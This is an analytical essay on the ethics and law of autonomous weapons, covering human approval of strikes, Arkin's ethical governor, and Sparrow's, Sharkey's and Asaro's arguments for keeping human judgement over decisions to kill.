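If ten drones arrive together, an operator who judges them one at a time has 30 ÷ 10 = 3 seconds for each. This assumes the base has enough interceptors to fire at all ten at once. If it had to fire one after another, the operator would have even less time.

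| Drone speed | Time to decide about one drone | Time per drone if ten arrive together |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s (180 km/h) | 30 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 75 m/s (270 km/h) | 13.3 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| 100 m/s (360 km/h) | 5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 125 m/s (450 km/h) | None | None |
| 200 m/s (720 km/h) | None; even an instant decision comes 7.5 seconds too late | None |

Doubling the speed from 50 to 100 metres per second removes five-sixths of the operator's decision time, because the machine still takes 20 seconds. At 125 metres per second, those 20 seconds take up the whole period, so no operator, however well trained, can approve a shot in time.

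The defenders can recover some of this time. A radar that detected the faster drones at 5,500 metres would restore the full 30 seconds at 100 metres per second. Five operators sharing the ten slow drones would have 15 seconds for each drone. Or one operator could spend the whole 30 seconds deciding whether to approve firing on all ten as a group, but he would need good grounds for thinking every object in the group was hostile.

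Suppose one of the ten is a medical helicopter that the software has misidentified as a drone. The operator would recognise it if he looked, but he needs 7 seconds to judge each object and has time for only four. Under approval, the system holds fire on the other six, and five or six enemy drones reach the base. Under veto, it fires at all six, and if the operator checks the objects in random order, there is a 60 per cent chance that the helicopter is among them. The choice of default therefore determines whether people on the base or people in the air bear the risk of his running out of time. The helicopter crew would have an obvious reason to object if a commander under heavy attack chose the veto to protect the base.

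### Will armies give up human approval?

Sparrow predicted in 2007 that commanders would keep choosing to let machines decide when to fire. While writing his paper, he contacted the manager of Future Combat Systems, a US Army project to build a largely robotic ground force, who was quick to insist that a person would approve any decision to open fire. Sparrow accepted that human approval would avoid the moral problems in the "short-to-medium term", but he did not expect the requirement to last.

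He thought it inconsistent to develop autonomous weapons for good military reasons and then refuse to let them use their autonomy. The pressures that lead armies to buy robots, he argued, also lead them to let the robots choose targets. He gave three reasons why the operator would become a liability. Combat is speeding up, especially in the air, and will often leave a human too little time to make a vital decision. An enemy can jam or attack the radio link between operator and weapon. And once one country has weapons that work without an operator, others will have a powerful incentive to follow, because weapons that wait for a human will tend to lose against them.

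His claim that the pressures are the same is only partly right. By his own account, the military wanted uncrewed aircraft because they would spare friendly lives and cost less than piloted ones. Remote control already spares those lives by letting the operator sit far from the fighting, so that motive is no reason to remove the operator. Cost is still a reason if one person can supervise many machines but approve attacks for only a few.

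The drone calculation supports the argument from speed, within limits. A person cannot approve each shot against incoming weapons above a certain speed, and a large enough number of slower ones makes approval nearly impossible too. But in this example the attacker sets the pace. An army considering whether to bomb a parked truck or a bridge can often wait while someone checks what is there. The truck may get away in the meantime, which is a real military loss, but a much smaller one than losing a base. The argument is also mainly against requiring approval for each shot. Giving a person a veto need not slow the machine at all, although a veto provides little control if nobody has time to use it.

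Jamming creates the opposite pattern. The operator of a base's defences can sit beside them and use a cable, so the enemy has no radio link to jam. A drone deep in enemy territory needs a radio link, and without it the operator can neither approve an attack nor veto one. The war in Ukraine has shown how strongly this pushes armies towards autonomy. But an army can still program a drone that loses its link to turn back, to finish an attack on the target its operator chose, or to look for a new target. Finishing the attack delegates far less to the machine than looking for a new target, and jamming alone does not justify letting a drone look for one.

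Sparrow's third reason describes an incentive to remove the operator, but armies also have incentives to keep one. They do not want their weapons to shoot down their own aircraft or start a battle that no commander ordered. Asaro warned that interacting machines might escalate a conflict, citing the stock market's "Flash Crash" of May 2010, in which automated trading accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points in the Dow Jones index. He also quoted Paul Scharre of the US defence secretary's office, who wrote in 2011 that building autonomous weapons "that fail safely is the harder task". Generals as well as philosophers would recognise these concerns, although a desperate war may override them.

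Nearly twenty years after Sparrow wrote, the evidence for his prediction is mixed. Warships had automatic guns long before his paper, and the Pentagon predicts in its revised targeting manual of April 2026 that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems. Yet a small attack drone in Ukraine still typically needs a crew of three to six. This does not refute Sparrow, because he gave no date. He seems to have been right that there is pressure toward autonomy, but he has not shown that it will remove people from every kind of attack.

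### Limiting the handoff

One reply to Sparrow is that armies can let a machine fire without human approval of each shot, but only in a certain place, for a certain time and against certain types of target. The Harpy is already limited to one type of target, since, as the Blog of the APA notes, it attacks military radars and not human beings.

The commander of the invented base could apply all three. He might allow automatic fire for twenty minutes after a warning, within 3,000 metres of the base, and only at small objects flying towards it faster than 40 metres per second. After that, the system would again need approval for each shot unless he renewed the permission. Nobody would approve individual shots during the twenty minutes, but the commander, who knew the local situation, would have decided when and where the machine could fire, and could have checked beforehand whether any friendly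 flights were due.

Each limit is only as reliable as the facts it depends on. A limit by type depends on what the sensors can recognise, so the size rule protects the medical helicopter only if the radar measures the helicopter correctly. An attack on a radar may also kill its crew, even though the weapon does not target people. Limits of place and time work well around a warship in an empty sea but poorly in a city, where a street that was empty when the commander gave permission may be crowded ten minutes later. *Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes, 2021) leaves open how far a person can be from an act, in distance or time, and still control it.

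Sparrow could answer that the pressures he described will also erode the limits. When drones become faster, the commander will want a larger area, and during a long siege he may renew the permission every twenty minutes, making it effectively permanent. This is a serious worry, but it is easier to detect when these limits are loosened than when a rule that merely requires an operator's approval is. An operator who approves everything in three seconds still appears in the records as a person in the loop. To extend the area from three kilometres to thirty, a commander has to change a number that a superior or an inspector can read.

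## The case for military robots and the replies to it

Defenders of military robots mainly argue that robots keep soldiers out of danger and may one day break the laws of war less often than soldiers do. The first argument applies to remote-controlled robots as well as autonomous ones. The second, which Arkin developed, is the main moral case for letting the machine itself decide when to fire.

### Robots that spare soldiers

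The case for military robots is easiest to make for bomb disposal. American troops had almost no robots for this work when the Iraq war began, and thousands by 2010. Dabringer (2010), in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, reports that bomb technicians counted every mangled robot that came in for repair as at least one life saved. If a robot could defuse a bomb equally well, an officer who sent a technician instead would be risking a life needlessly.

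In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser turned this thought into the principle of unnecessary risk, which holds that anyone who orders another person to accomplish a good goal must not expose that person to potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps to accomplish the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The duty holds other things being equal, and only if the safer means are not unjust and do not make the world worse. Applying the principle to drones, Strawser concludes in a passage quoted by the Blog of the APA that a military engaged in a just action must use them in place of crewed aircraft if it can do so "without a significant loss of capability". According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014), he regarded drones as one more step in a long history of protecting warriors by moving them further from their enemies.

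The principle protects only an army's own soldiers. Asaro (2010), in *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, warned that taking soldiers off the battlefield shifts the risk to civilians, and pointed out that the ratio of civilians to soldiers killed in America's wars had risen over the previous century as weapons improved. But many of the later wars were fought against guerrillas who lived among civilians, so one cannot conclude from the ratio that protecting soldiers causes civilian deaths. Strawser's condition that the safer means must be just would also rule out an unfair shift of risk. Robots may even make civilians safer, because a commander can send an uncrewed aircraft low through enemy fire for a better look at a target when he would not order a pilot to take that risk.

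Other critics object to the imbalance itself. The legal scholar Paul Kahn argued that an army that runs no risk is engaged in something closer to policing than to war, and the police may not kill bystanders or people who have done nothing wrong. The philosopher Jai Galliott discussed this asymmetry in a reply to Strawser. But soldiers have never owed their enemies an even fight. A sniper or an artillery crew often faces little danger from the people it kills, and few people think this alone makes the killing wrong.

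Strawser did not extend his duty to cover autonomous weapons, because he thought the principled objections to them were strong enough to override it. Erich Riesen, who wrote the essay on the Blog of the APA, thinks he should have. Riesen's version of the principle covers psychological and moral risk as well as the risk of death. A drone pilot in Nevada is unlikely to be shot, but she may develop post-traumatic stress or feel guilty about killing a civilian by mistake. Riesen concludes that if an autonomous weapon obeyed the laws of war as well as an average drone crew does, the army would have a strong reason to use it and spare the crew.

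The size of this benefit is uncertain. Dabringer mentions claims that drone crews suffer about as much combat stress as troops in Iraq, but also later reports from the US Air Force that the effect might be much smaller. The war in Ukraine may offer a better argument. Crews of small drones there work close enough to the front for the enemy to hunt them, and more autonomy could let them work from further back. Both arguments, though, start from the assumption that the weapon already complies with the law as well as a person would.

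### Cheaper wars

A government that expects few of its soldiers to die may go to war more readily. Asaro raised this objection in *How Just Could a Robot War Be?* (2008), which examined military robots using Michael Walzer's version of just war theory. He concluded that autonomous technology gives rise to "deep contradictions" in the principles meant to govern war and in people's intuitions. For example, a state owes its soldiers protection, but the danger to them also helps restrain it from attacking other people.

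Sharkey, in *Killing Made Easy*, describes this restraint in the United States, where fear of "body bags" has discouraged military action since the Vietnam War. American politicians speak of the Dover test, which is a judgment of how much the number of dead soldiers will hurt a government at the next election. The test is named after the air base in Delaware that receives the coffins of soldiers killed abroad. A war fought by robots would pass it easily, and voters might care about little except the financial cost.

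The objection does not require that robots cause many extra wars. Robots save lives overall only if

wars fought anyway × soldiers saved in each > extra wars × deaths in each extra war

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that robots save 1,000 soldiers in each of ten wars. One extra war that kills 15,000 people would outweigh the 10,000 lives saved, so the objection is worth taking seriously even if robots make leaders only slightly more willing to go to war. But some wars are worth fighting. A lower threshold for war might have led some government to intervene in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, which would have been a reason to welcome that change.

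Roff takes the strictest view in *Lethal autonomous weapons and jus ad bellum proportionality*. She argues that a state must consider how its planned use of autonomous weapons affects whether going to war is proportionate, and that even the clearest case of defence against an unjust aggressor would be impermissible if the state used these weapons. This is hard to accept in the case of a small country that would otherwise lose its independence.

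Riesen gives the familiar reply that the objection applies to any technology that makes war safer. He adds that it is an empirical question how far safer wars lower the threshold for going to war, and that critics need some reason to think autonomous weapons will differ from earlier inventions. He is right that the objection isn't specific to autonomous weapons, but it may be true of both them and older technologies such as high-altitude bombing. There may also be a difference in degree, because body armour only reduces the number of soldiers killed, while a force made up entirely of robots would lose none.

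Asaro's best evidence is the American drone campaign in Pakistan. The United States was not at war with Pakistan, and neither government wanted American troops there. Sending pilots or commandos would have risked their capture and an open breach between the two countries. Asaro thinks the United States could not have maintained a lethal presence there without drones. Sharkey cites Pakistani press reports that the strikes killed fourteen al-Qaeda leaders and possibly more than six hundred civilians, although he stresses that nobody knows the true figure.

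The same campaign could support the opposite conclusion. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War* (Wood, 2022) argues that states can use autonomous weapons as an alternative to war, which gives them more options and can help secure peace. Drones prevented something worse if the United States would otherwise have sent an army into Pakistan, but they caused the deaths if it would otherwise have done nothing. Asaro thinks it would have done nothing comparable, which seems more plausible, but one campaign cannot settle the general question.

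Survey experiments can test part of it by describing the same military operation to different groups of people and varying the weapon. The political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke did this with American respondents in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) and found that drones had important but qualified effects on support. However, they studied remotely piloted drones, and voters' opinions are only one of the things a cabinet considers before it attacks.

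*Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* calls it a pressing worry that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for war, but criticises those who raise it for overlooking how hard it is to calculate whether a war will do more harm than good. The same difficulty applies to predictions that robots will save lives. The worry is about how little a state stands to lose by fighting, and remote control already reduces those losses. The worry therefore supports stricter rules on who may start a war, such as requiring a vote in parliament, more clearly than a rule about who or what selects the target.

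### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Arkin's project began with a three-year grant of $300,000 from the US Army Research Office, which he sought in 2006. Communications of the ACM reports that he planned to spend the first year surveying opinion, the second designing a system and the third testing a prototype. He did not claim that a robot could be perfectly ethical. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, claims only that robots can eventually do better than human soldiers, and he gives six reasons:

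- A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure what it is looking at.
- Its sensors may become better suited to the battlefield than human eyes and ears.
- Engineers can build it without the fear, anger or frustration that cloud a soldier's judgement.
- It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
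- It can combine information from more sources, and faster, before it fires.
- In a mixed team it could watch everyone's conduct and report violations, and its presence might deter them.

The argument about self-protection is the most persuasive. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car speeding towards him has a few seconds to decide whether it carries a bomb or a family whose brakes have failed, and he may die if he waits. A robot can wait because it doesn't have to protect itself. Asaro offers some indirect support for this argument. He notes that airstrikes by conventional aircraft and commando raids had killed far more Afghan civilians than drones had, and he thinks the raids killed so many partly because commandos are vulnerable and want to survive. Many Afghan households kept guns, and residents who came out armed when they heard shooting looked like a threat. He also warns that the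 totals can't be compared fairly, because drones had flown fewer armed missions and carried smaller weapons than other aircraft.

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's Office, which asked about 1,300 soldiers and 450 Marines in Iraq about their mental health and their conduct. About 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants, meaning that they had needlessly damaged property or hit or kicked someone. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to obtain important information, and 17 per cent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Arkin's list gives separate figures for some of the other answers:

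| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

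In *Robots in War*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) quote the survey's summary, which agrees with Arkin's list. They add that the same office's next survey found similar results.

The survey supports Arkin's point about emotion. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, and losing a member of the team was associated with more violations. The survey is weaker evidence for his main claim, because it shows that human conduct could be much better but contains no information about robots. The people who "did not agree" that they would report a killing may also include some who were undecided. Most of the mistreatment consisted of property damage and blows, so the 10 per cent figure cannot be read as a rate of unlawful killing. And a weapon that only decides when to shoot would not prevent torture in a prison.

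Arkin also cites the historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed after interviewing American infantrymen in the Second World War that only about 15 per cent had fired at the enemy when they had the chance. Critics have attacked Marshall's methods, as Sharkey notes, but other studies of past battles also suggest that many soldiers are reluctant to kill. Arkin lists this reluctance among the difficulties of creating effective soldiers, but it also sometimes protects people, and a robot would not have it. Sharkey adds that a machine without anger also lacks sympathy and remorse. This is true, though a machine that never shot unlawfully would not need either to avoid committing a massacre.

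### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's design adds four components to the software that controls a robot. They work at different stages of a mission.

Before the mission, a *responsibility advisor* shows the operators what they are authorising and who will be responsible for it. It can use the plain-language explanation attached to each rule in the system, and it is meant to make clear who takes responsibility when someone overrides a rule.

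During the mission, *ethical behavioural control* shapes the robot's options for action. Engineers build the limits into the routines that generate its behaviour, so that unlawful attacks should not be among those options.

The *ethical governor* then checks any lethal action the robot proposes. It sits between the software that proposes the action and the motors and weapons that carry it out, and it can block an attack. Arkin named it after the mechanical governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them from running too fast.

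After a strike, an *ethical adaptor* raises a number that Arkin calls guilt if the strike did more harm than the system predicted. As the number passes set levels, the robot loses the use of more of its weapons. The number is a control setting and involves no feeling. An obvious weakness is that the robot must detect its own mistake. If it destroys a bus that it misidentified as a troop carrier, and still classifies the wreck as a troop carrier, the number stays at zero.

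The governor has the most detailed rule. Let ρ be the attack that the robot proposes, let F be the set of active prohibitions and let O be the set of active obligations. Each prohibition describes a forbidden situation, such as an attack near a hospital. Each obligation describes a situation in which the mission's rules of engagement require force. The governor permits ρ only if

for every c in F, c(ρ) is false, and for at least one c in O, c(ρ) is true

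A robot with no orders to use force cannot fire at anything, even a legitimate target. Before the governor applies this rule, it requires that someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility, that the attack is militarily necessary, and that the robot is certain enough of what the target is. Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in a permanent store, and two people must give permission to change them. Rules of engagement go into a temporary store for each mission.

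In a hypothetical case, a drone has orders to destroy rocket launchers within a marked zone, but only if it is at least 90 per cent certain. It finds a launcher on a truck beside a mosque, and an hour later it finds the same truck on an open road near a farmhouse.

| Check | Beside the mosque | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Is the robot certain enough? | Yes, 96% | Yes, 96% |
| Does the attack violate a prohibition? | Yes, it is too close to a religious building | No |
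| Does an obligation require force? | The governor does not get this far | Yes, the order to destroy launchers |
| Result | No attack; the drone informs its operator and replans | The governor goes on to choose a weapon |

With the truck on the road, another part of the governor estimates the harm to civilians. It starts with the most effective weapon and compares all the positions from which the drone could release it and still destroy the truck. Suppose the commander will accept at most two expected civilian deaths for this target. Even from the best position, the drone's bomb would cause four expected deaths, so the governor checks a large missile, which would cause two from its best position. This is within the limit, so the governor allows the strike and the drone fires.

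But the drone also carries a small missile that would have destroyed the truck and killed nobody. The published procedure stops at the first weapon with an acceptable result, so it never reaches that missile. The precautions rule requires the attacker to choose the weapon that minimizes civilian harm, so a lawful governor would have to keep searching. A programmer could correct this in an afternoon, but it is harder to say where the commander's limit of two deaths came from.

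### Sharkey's technical objections

The governor can apply its rules correctly only if the information it receives is accurate. A major assumption of Arkin and his colleagues' work was that robots would eventually identify targets accurately despite the confusion of battle. Sharkey rejects this assumption on two grounds.

Programming a robot to spare civilians raises two problems. The first is that nobody can write the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot" without a definition of "civilian" that a computer can apply. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to certain categories of combatant, which is of little use for programming a machine to classify a man in a field. The second is that the robot needs the relevant facts from its sensors, and Sharkey thought these could show that something was a human, or at least an animal, but not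 much more. Where fighters wear no uniform, a soldier has to judge what people intend. Sharkey's examples include children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead.

Arkin accepts that identifying combatants is one of several "daunting problems remaining", and expects better sensors to help. His stronger answer is that a robot can accept the risk of treating doubtful cases as civilians, which the 1977 protocol requires anyway. In the governor this depends on the certainty threshold, which works as intended only if the robot's certainty matches the actual probability that a target is a combatant. Suppose a town has 990 civilians and 10 fighters, and a robot correctly recognises 95 per cent of fighters and mistakes only 1 per cent of civilians for fighters. It will mark about 9.5 fighters and 9.9 civilians as targets, so more than half of the people it marks are civilians,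 even though it classifies 99 per cent of civilians correctly. A governor with a 90 per cent threshold would stop all these attacks if the robot took the make-up of the town into account when calculating its certainty, but would allow them if the robot used only its classifier's accuracy in the laboratory.

Restraint also has military disadvantages. An enemy who learns that the robot holds its fire near children will stay near them, and a commander may find a robot that seldom fires useless. The commander sets the robot's threshold for firing before each mission, so he can lower it. Soldiers face the same pressure, but they may object if told to take less care, whereas the robot will apply the new threshold.

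John Canning, an engineer with the US Navy, proposed avoiding the problem by letting machines attack only weapons. His "dream machine" would destroy a rifle and spare the person holding it. Riesen likes this idea because a robot can take the risk of disarming people, which a frightened soldier cannot. Sharkey replies that in most cases a machine could not hit the weapon without hitting its owner, and he imagines a robot shooting a girl who points her ice cream at it. Canning's proposal makes more sense for a radar or an empty tank than for a rifle.

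Better sensors would not answer Sharkey's objection about proportionality. The legal rule gives no unit for comparing civilian harm with military advantage, and Sharkey finds no known measure that could do so. The military advantage is also uncertain, because it depends on whether the target is really there. He cites a Predator crew in Afghanistan who thought a man was Osama bin Laden and fired. The three people they killed were later reported to be local men collecting scrap metal.

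Arkin's system deals with this by leaving the value judgements to people. The commander decides how important the target is and how much harm is too much, and the governor looks for an attack within that limit. Riesen defends this approach in general terms, arguing that experiments, rather than philosophical argument, have to settle whether machines can reliably carry out judgements that people have made in advance. But a judgement made in advance can go out of date. Two civilian deaths might be defensible in an attack on a launcher that is about to fire on a crowded town, but not in an attack on the same launcher an hour after its crew has run out of rockets. If nobody foresaw the change, the limit stays at two. A rule could cover the lack of rockets, but it might not cover the next change, such as a ceasefire offer or a wedding at the farmhouse.

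Asaro argues similarly that robots cannot do the interpretation that the laws of war as a whole require, so their designers do it beforehand, on assumptions that may not hold in the field. He also asks whether an enemy soldier who threatens only a robot poses enough of a threat to justify killing him. The law generally allows the killing, but whether it is morally justified is much less clear, and Arkin's own argument that robots need not defend themselves makes it harder to justify.

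### A soldier with the same equipment

Arkin compares a future robot with today's soldier, but an army that could build the robot could also give its technology to the soldier. Asaro therefore asked why anyone would invest in improving the ethical performance of robots before that of people. He liked Arkin's governor and thought it compatible with human control, since it could warn an operator who was about to fire unlawfully and require a deliberate override. He also wanted engineers to study how people make lethal decisions, and to build displays that show where information came from and how far to trust it. Sharkey would rather spend the money on training and monitoring troops.

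This comparison weakens most of Arkin's six reasons. An operator can use the robot's sensors, and software can combine the information for her. A remote-controlled robot can be sacrificed as easily as an autonomous one, so its operator can also risk waiting. Its cameras can record violations whether a person or software controls the gun. Arkin's points about emotion, people's habit of seeing what they expect to see, and speed remain.

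Arkin replies to each of these. He notes that remote operators have also abused their weapons, and that distance can produce "numbed killing", in which operators no longer feel that they are killing anyone. The crew of the *Vincennes* had one of the most advanced radar systems of its time and still misread what it showed. He also argues that some weapons will be too fast and too numerous for people to direct. This argument is convincing for defence against missiles but not for most attacks on people.

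The *Vincennes* case is awkward for both sides. It shows that good information does not prevent human error, but a governor that could block the crew's shot, and could not fire by itself, would have helped. Suppose a person wrongly approves 5 per cent of the unlawful attacks put before her, and a governor wrongly approves 4 per cent. If their errors are independent and both must approve an attack, only 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2 per cent of unlawful attacks get through. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because both tend to make mistakes in the same difficult cases and an operator who trusts the governor may stop checking. Requiring both approvals would also block more lawful attacks. Even so, Arkin needs to show that an autonomous robot does better than a person and a governor together, and comparing it with an unaided soldier cannot show that.

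Arkin might answer that the choice will not remain open, because he starts by predicting that armies will eventually use autonomous robots. *Moral Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes humans as "progressively pushed further downstream" in the decisions of such systems. If so, building in the laws of war is better than leaving them out. This limited argument is sound, and someone who wants a ban could accept it as a second-best policy. Umbrello and De Bellis go further, concluding that lethal autonomous weapons should replace people in war if the weapons are ethical, but this condition assumes an answer to the question Arkin was investigating.

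### What testing and better perception could settle

Arkin's group ran its prototype governor in a simulator, not in combat, and Arkin wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether the venture would succeed. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, "if ever", the Pentagon intended to use the system. No public study has compared how often autonomous weapons and soldiers break the laws of war in similar conditions.

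Such a study would need a lot of data. Suppose soldiers attack unlawfully in one engagement out of every 1,000. By a standard statistical rule, a robot that makes no errors in *n* independent trials has, with 95 per cent confidence, an error rate below about 3/*n*. Showing that the robot does better than the soldiers would therefore take about 3,000 engagements without a single unlawful attack. Simulated engagements are easy to produce, but they contain only the situations that somebody thought to simulate. After real engagements, investigators often cannot establish who was a civilian.

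Image-recognition software can now distinguish many kinds of object and describe what people in a picture are doing, so Sharkey's claim that a robot's sensors can detect little more than the presence of a human no longer holds. Ukraine's drones in Operation Spiderweb reportedly used such software to identify Russian aircraft. If the robot in the invented town mistook 0.1 per cent of civilians for fighters instead of 1 per cent, the share of civilians among the people it marked would fall from one in two to about one in ten.

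Reliable target recognition would be easiest where the target looks different from everything nearby, as a bomber on a runway does. A farmer and an off-duty insurgent in the same clothes may look identical even to a perfect camera, and the difference between them may lie in what they did last night. Enemies will also try to deceive the software. Better perception does not provide a measure of proportionality, and it helps human operators using the same software as well as robots acting alone. Successful tests, however many, cannot refute the view that machines should not decide to kill people even if they make fewer errors, or Sparrow's view in *Robots and Respect* that using such weapons fails to respect their targets.

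## Asaro's argument against delegating the decision to kill

Asaro wanted a case for banning autonomous weapons that would hold even if the weapons came to make fewer mistakes than soldiers do. He set it out in 2012 in the ICRC's journal, drawing on the laws of war and on human rights law, which protects people in peacetime as well. His article does not number its steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

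1. Killing someone in war is legitimate only if the attack meets conditions such as distinction, proportionality and military necessity, and applying these to a particular case takes interpretation.
2. Interpreting them is a duty of judgement that only a person can carry out.
3. Everyone has a right to life, which includes a right not to be killed unless someone has made that judgement.
4. When an automated process starts an attack by itself, nobody has made that judgement about the attack.
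5. So nobody may give an automated process the authority to start lethal attacks.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Asaro argues at length for the first two and mostly takes the fourth for granted.

None of these steps involves error rates. Asaro separates the empirical question of whether a computer could make such decisions acceptably well from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. He warned that people who object only to the technology's failures are left wondering when some clever programmer will fix them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics who think autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell targets from civilians misunderstand the rule of distinction and define the weapons too broadly. If that is right, it defeats those critics' empirical argument but does not affect Asaro's moral one.

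Asaro wrote that no known computer system could consider contradictory perspectives on a legal case and draw insight from them. That claim is now dated, since language models can set out opposing readings of a statute and argue for either, though not always reliably. His argument does not depend on it, because he would reject an automated judge however well it performed.

### A farmer with a rifle

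Asaro uses the case of civilians who fight to show that the laws of war need interpretation. A civilian loses protection from attack while taking a direct part in hostilities, and in 2009 the ICRC published guidance with three conditions for what counts as direct participation. Suppose two men are each shooting at soldiers from a farmhouse window. One is a villager who has joined an ambush, and the other is a farmer defending his family from soldiers who have come to murder them.

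| Condition | What it requires | Villager | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of harm | The act is likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill, injure or destroy what the law protects | Met | Met |
| Direct causation | The act, or a coordinated operation it belongs to, causes the harm in one step | Met | Met |
| Belligerent nexus | The person means to support one side in the conflict against another | Met | Not met, since he is defending his family from unlawful violence |

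The soldiers' army may lawfully attack the villager but not the farmer. A camera might show a man firing a rifle at troops in both cases. To tell them apart, an observer has to know what the soldiers are doing there and why the man is shooting. Asaro points out that the ICRC calls its text "guidance" because it helps a moral agent work through several layers of interpretation, rather than giving a rule for sorting people into two categories.

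The example supports the claim that the rules need interpretation, but it doesn't show that a person must do the interpreting, because a machine with the right facts might get the answer right where a frightened nineteen-year-old would not. Even opponents of a ban accept much of the claim about interpretation. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the legal scholars Anderson and Waxman describe weighing civilian harm against military advantage as a comparison of "apples and oranges". It has no accepted formula, so some military lawyers look for similar earlier cases.

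The philosopher MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, thinks people overestimate the difficulty. He imagines a machine judge that picks at random among the interpretations the parties to a case propose. It then searches past decisions for statements that support its choice, tries another interpretation if it finds none, and issues a verdict with reasons. He argues that if nobody knew how the machine worked, its verdicts might look perfectly plausible, because "good enough is all that law ever is".

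But in his courtroom the lawyers supply the interpretations, and nobody does this for the farmer. If one defensible reading spares the farmer and another does not, choosing at random would also break the rule that people count as civilians in cases of doubt. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, adds that legal rules are harder for a machine to follow than they look, because the rules are of different kinds, the meanings of their words vary, and applying them can require reasoning about the whole situation.

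### The comparison with courts

Asaro's main reason for requiring a human decision comes from legal due process, which he describes as essentially the right to question a rule and its application to one's own case, and to appeal to "informed human rationality and understanding". For example, a driver who gets a parking fine while taking an injured child to hospital can write to the authority and explain, and the official who reads her letter may decide that the rule was never meant for cases like hers. A program might accept the same excuse, but Asaro would not consider that enough, because he holds that human judgement is part of what makes something a system of justice. In his view, officials may use software to help them but must weigh the evidence and the alternative interpretations themselves.

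The obvious difficulty is that people targeted in war get no hearing even when a human decides to kill them, so replacing a sniper with a machine does not take one away. Asaro's best reply would be to compare the target with someone whose house the police want to search. A judge must consider whether the evidence is good enough for a warrant, and can refuse it, even though the suspect is absent and may not know about it. On this view, the target of an attack has a right to have someone consider the case against him, even if he cannot take part.

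This version of the analogy works well for a police force, or for a government that plans for weeks to kill a named man. It works less well for a tank battle, in which soldiers attack their enemies because of the side they are on, without anyone looking into what each one has done.

Asaro also argues that killing is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, and that nothing can guarantee this without human control, supervision and responsibility. But people sometimes kill on a whim, so human control does not guarantee it either. A machine that consistently applied a published rule would not be arbitrary in the usual sense. If "arbitrary" means that nobody considered the reasons in the particular case, Asaro has only restated the premise he needs to defend.

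Asaro's argument from military command is better. An officer may delegate the duty to judge an attack, but only to a subordinate who can take it on, and the officer must still oversee him. A machine cannot take on a duty, so an officer who hands the decision to a machine keeps the duty himself. This doesn't yet show that he has failed in it, because he might have carried it out before he switched the machine on.

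### Why a person at the screen is not enough

Asaro considers a human decision necessary for legitimate killing but not sufficient. He imagines a poorly trained person in front of a screen that shows one designated target after another, whose job is to verify each target and press a button. Such a person may be no better than an automaton. So he adds four conditions. Whoever makes the decision must

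- have enough time to deliberate,
- have suitable training,
- have the information that the decision depends on, and
- be accountable and responsible for it.

These conditions make his position more demanding than a rule that a person must approve every attack. An army could obey that rule while giving the operator three seconds per target, and Asaro would say that the operator was no longer exercising judgement. He anticipates the reply that a machine would do no worse than this operator. He accepts that this might be true, but says that people can always degrade an operator's working conditions until she performs like a machine, and that this is no reason to lower the standard for both.

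The demand for time seems to rule out a lot of ordinary fighting too. An infantryman who turns a corner and finds a rifle pointing at him has half a second to decide, and few people think he acts wrongly if he fires. Asaro answers that we excuse people who act under pressure, but shouldn't make acting under pressure the ideal. He places much of the blame on designers. Nobody chose to give the infantryman only half a second, but an engineer who builds a targeting system chooses how long its operator has, and Asaro considers it irresponsible to choose half a second.

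### What the law requires

Asaro claims that international humanitarian law already implicitly requires human judgement, and that a treaty would make this requirement explicit. Several lawyers have rejected the idea that the law already prohibits autonomous weapons. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, replied that Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* blurs the difference between weapons that are unlawful in themselves and unlawful uses of lawful weapons, such as shooting a prisoner with a rifle.

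Anderson and Waxman rely on the same distinction. The law prohibits a weapon in itself if nobody can aim it at a specific target, or if it inherently causes unnecessary suffering, like a warhead filled with glass that surgeons cannot find with X-rays. A weapon that selects its own targets need not have either fault. Whether an attack is lawful then depends on the circumstances, and the same system might be lawful to use against a submarine but not in a town. Crootof (2015) similarly concluded in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Proportionality* that the crucial question is how to regulate the use of these weapons.

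This is a good answer to the claim that present law already forbids every autonomous weapon. It is less effective against the treaty Asaro proposes, which would forbid a way of deciding to use force, regardless of the weapon. Asaro himself says that such a ban would be new in arms control.

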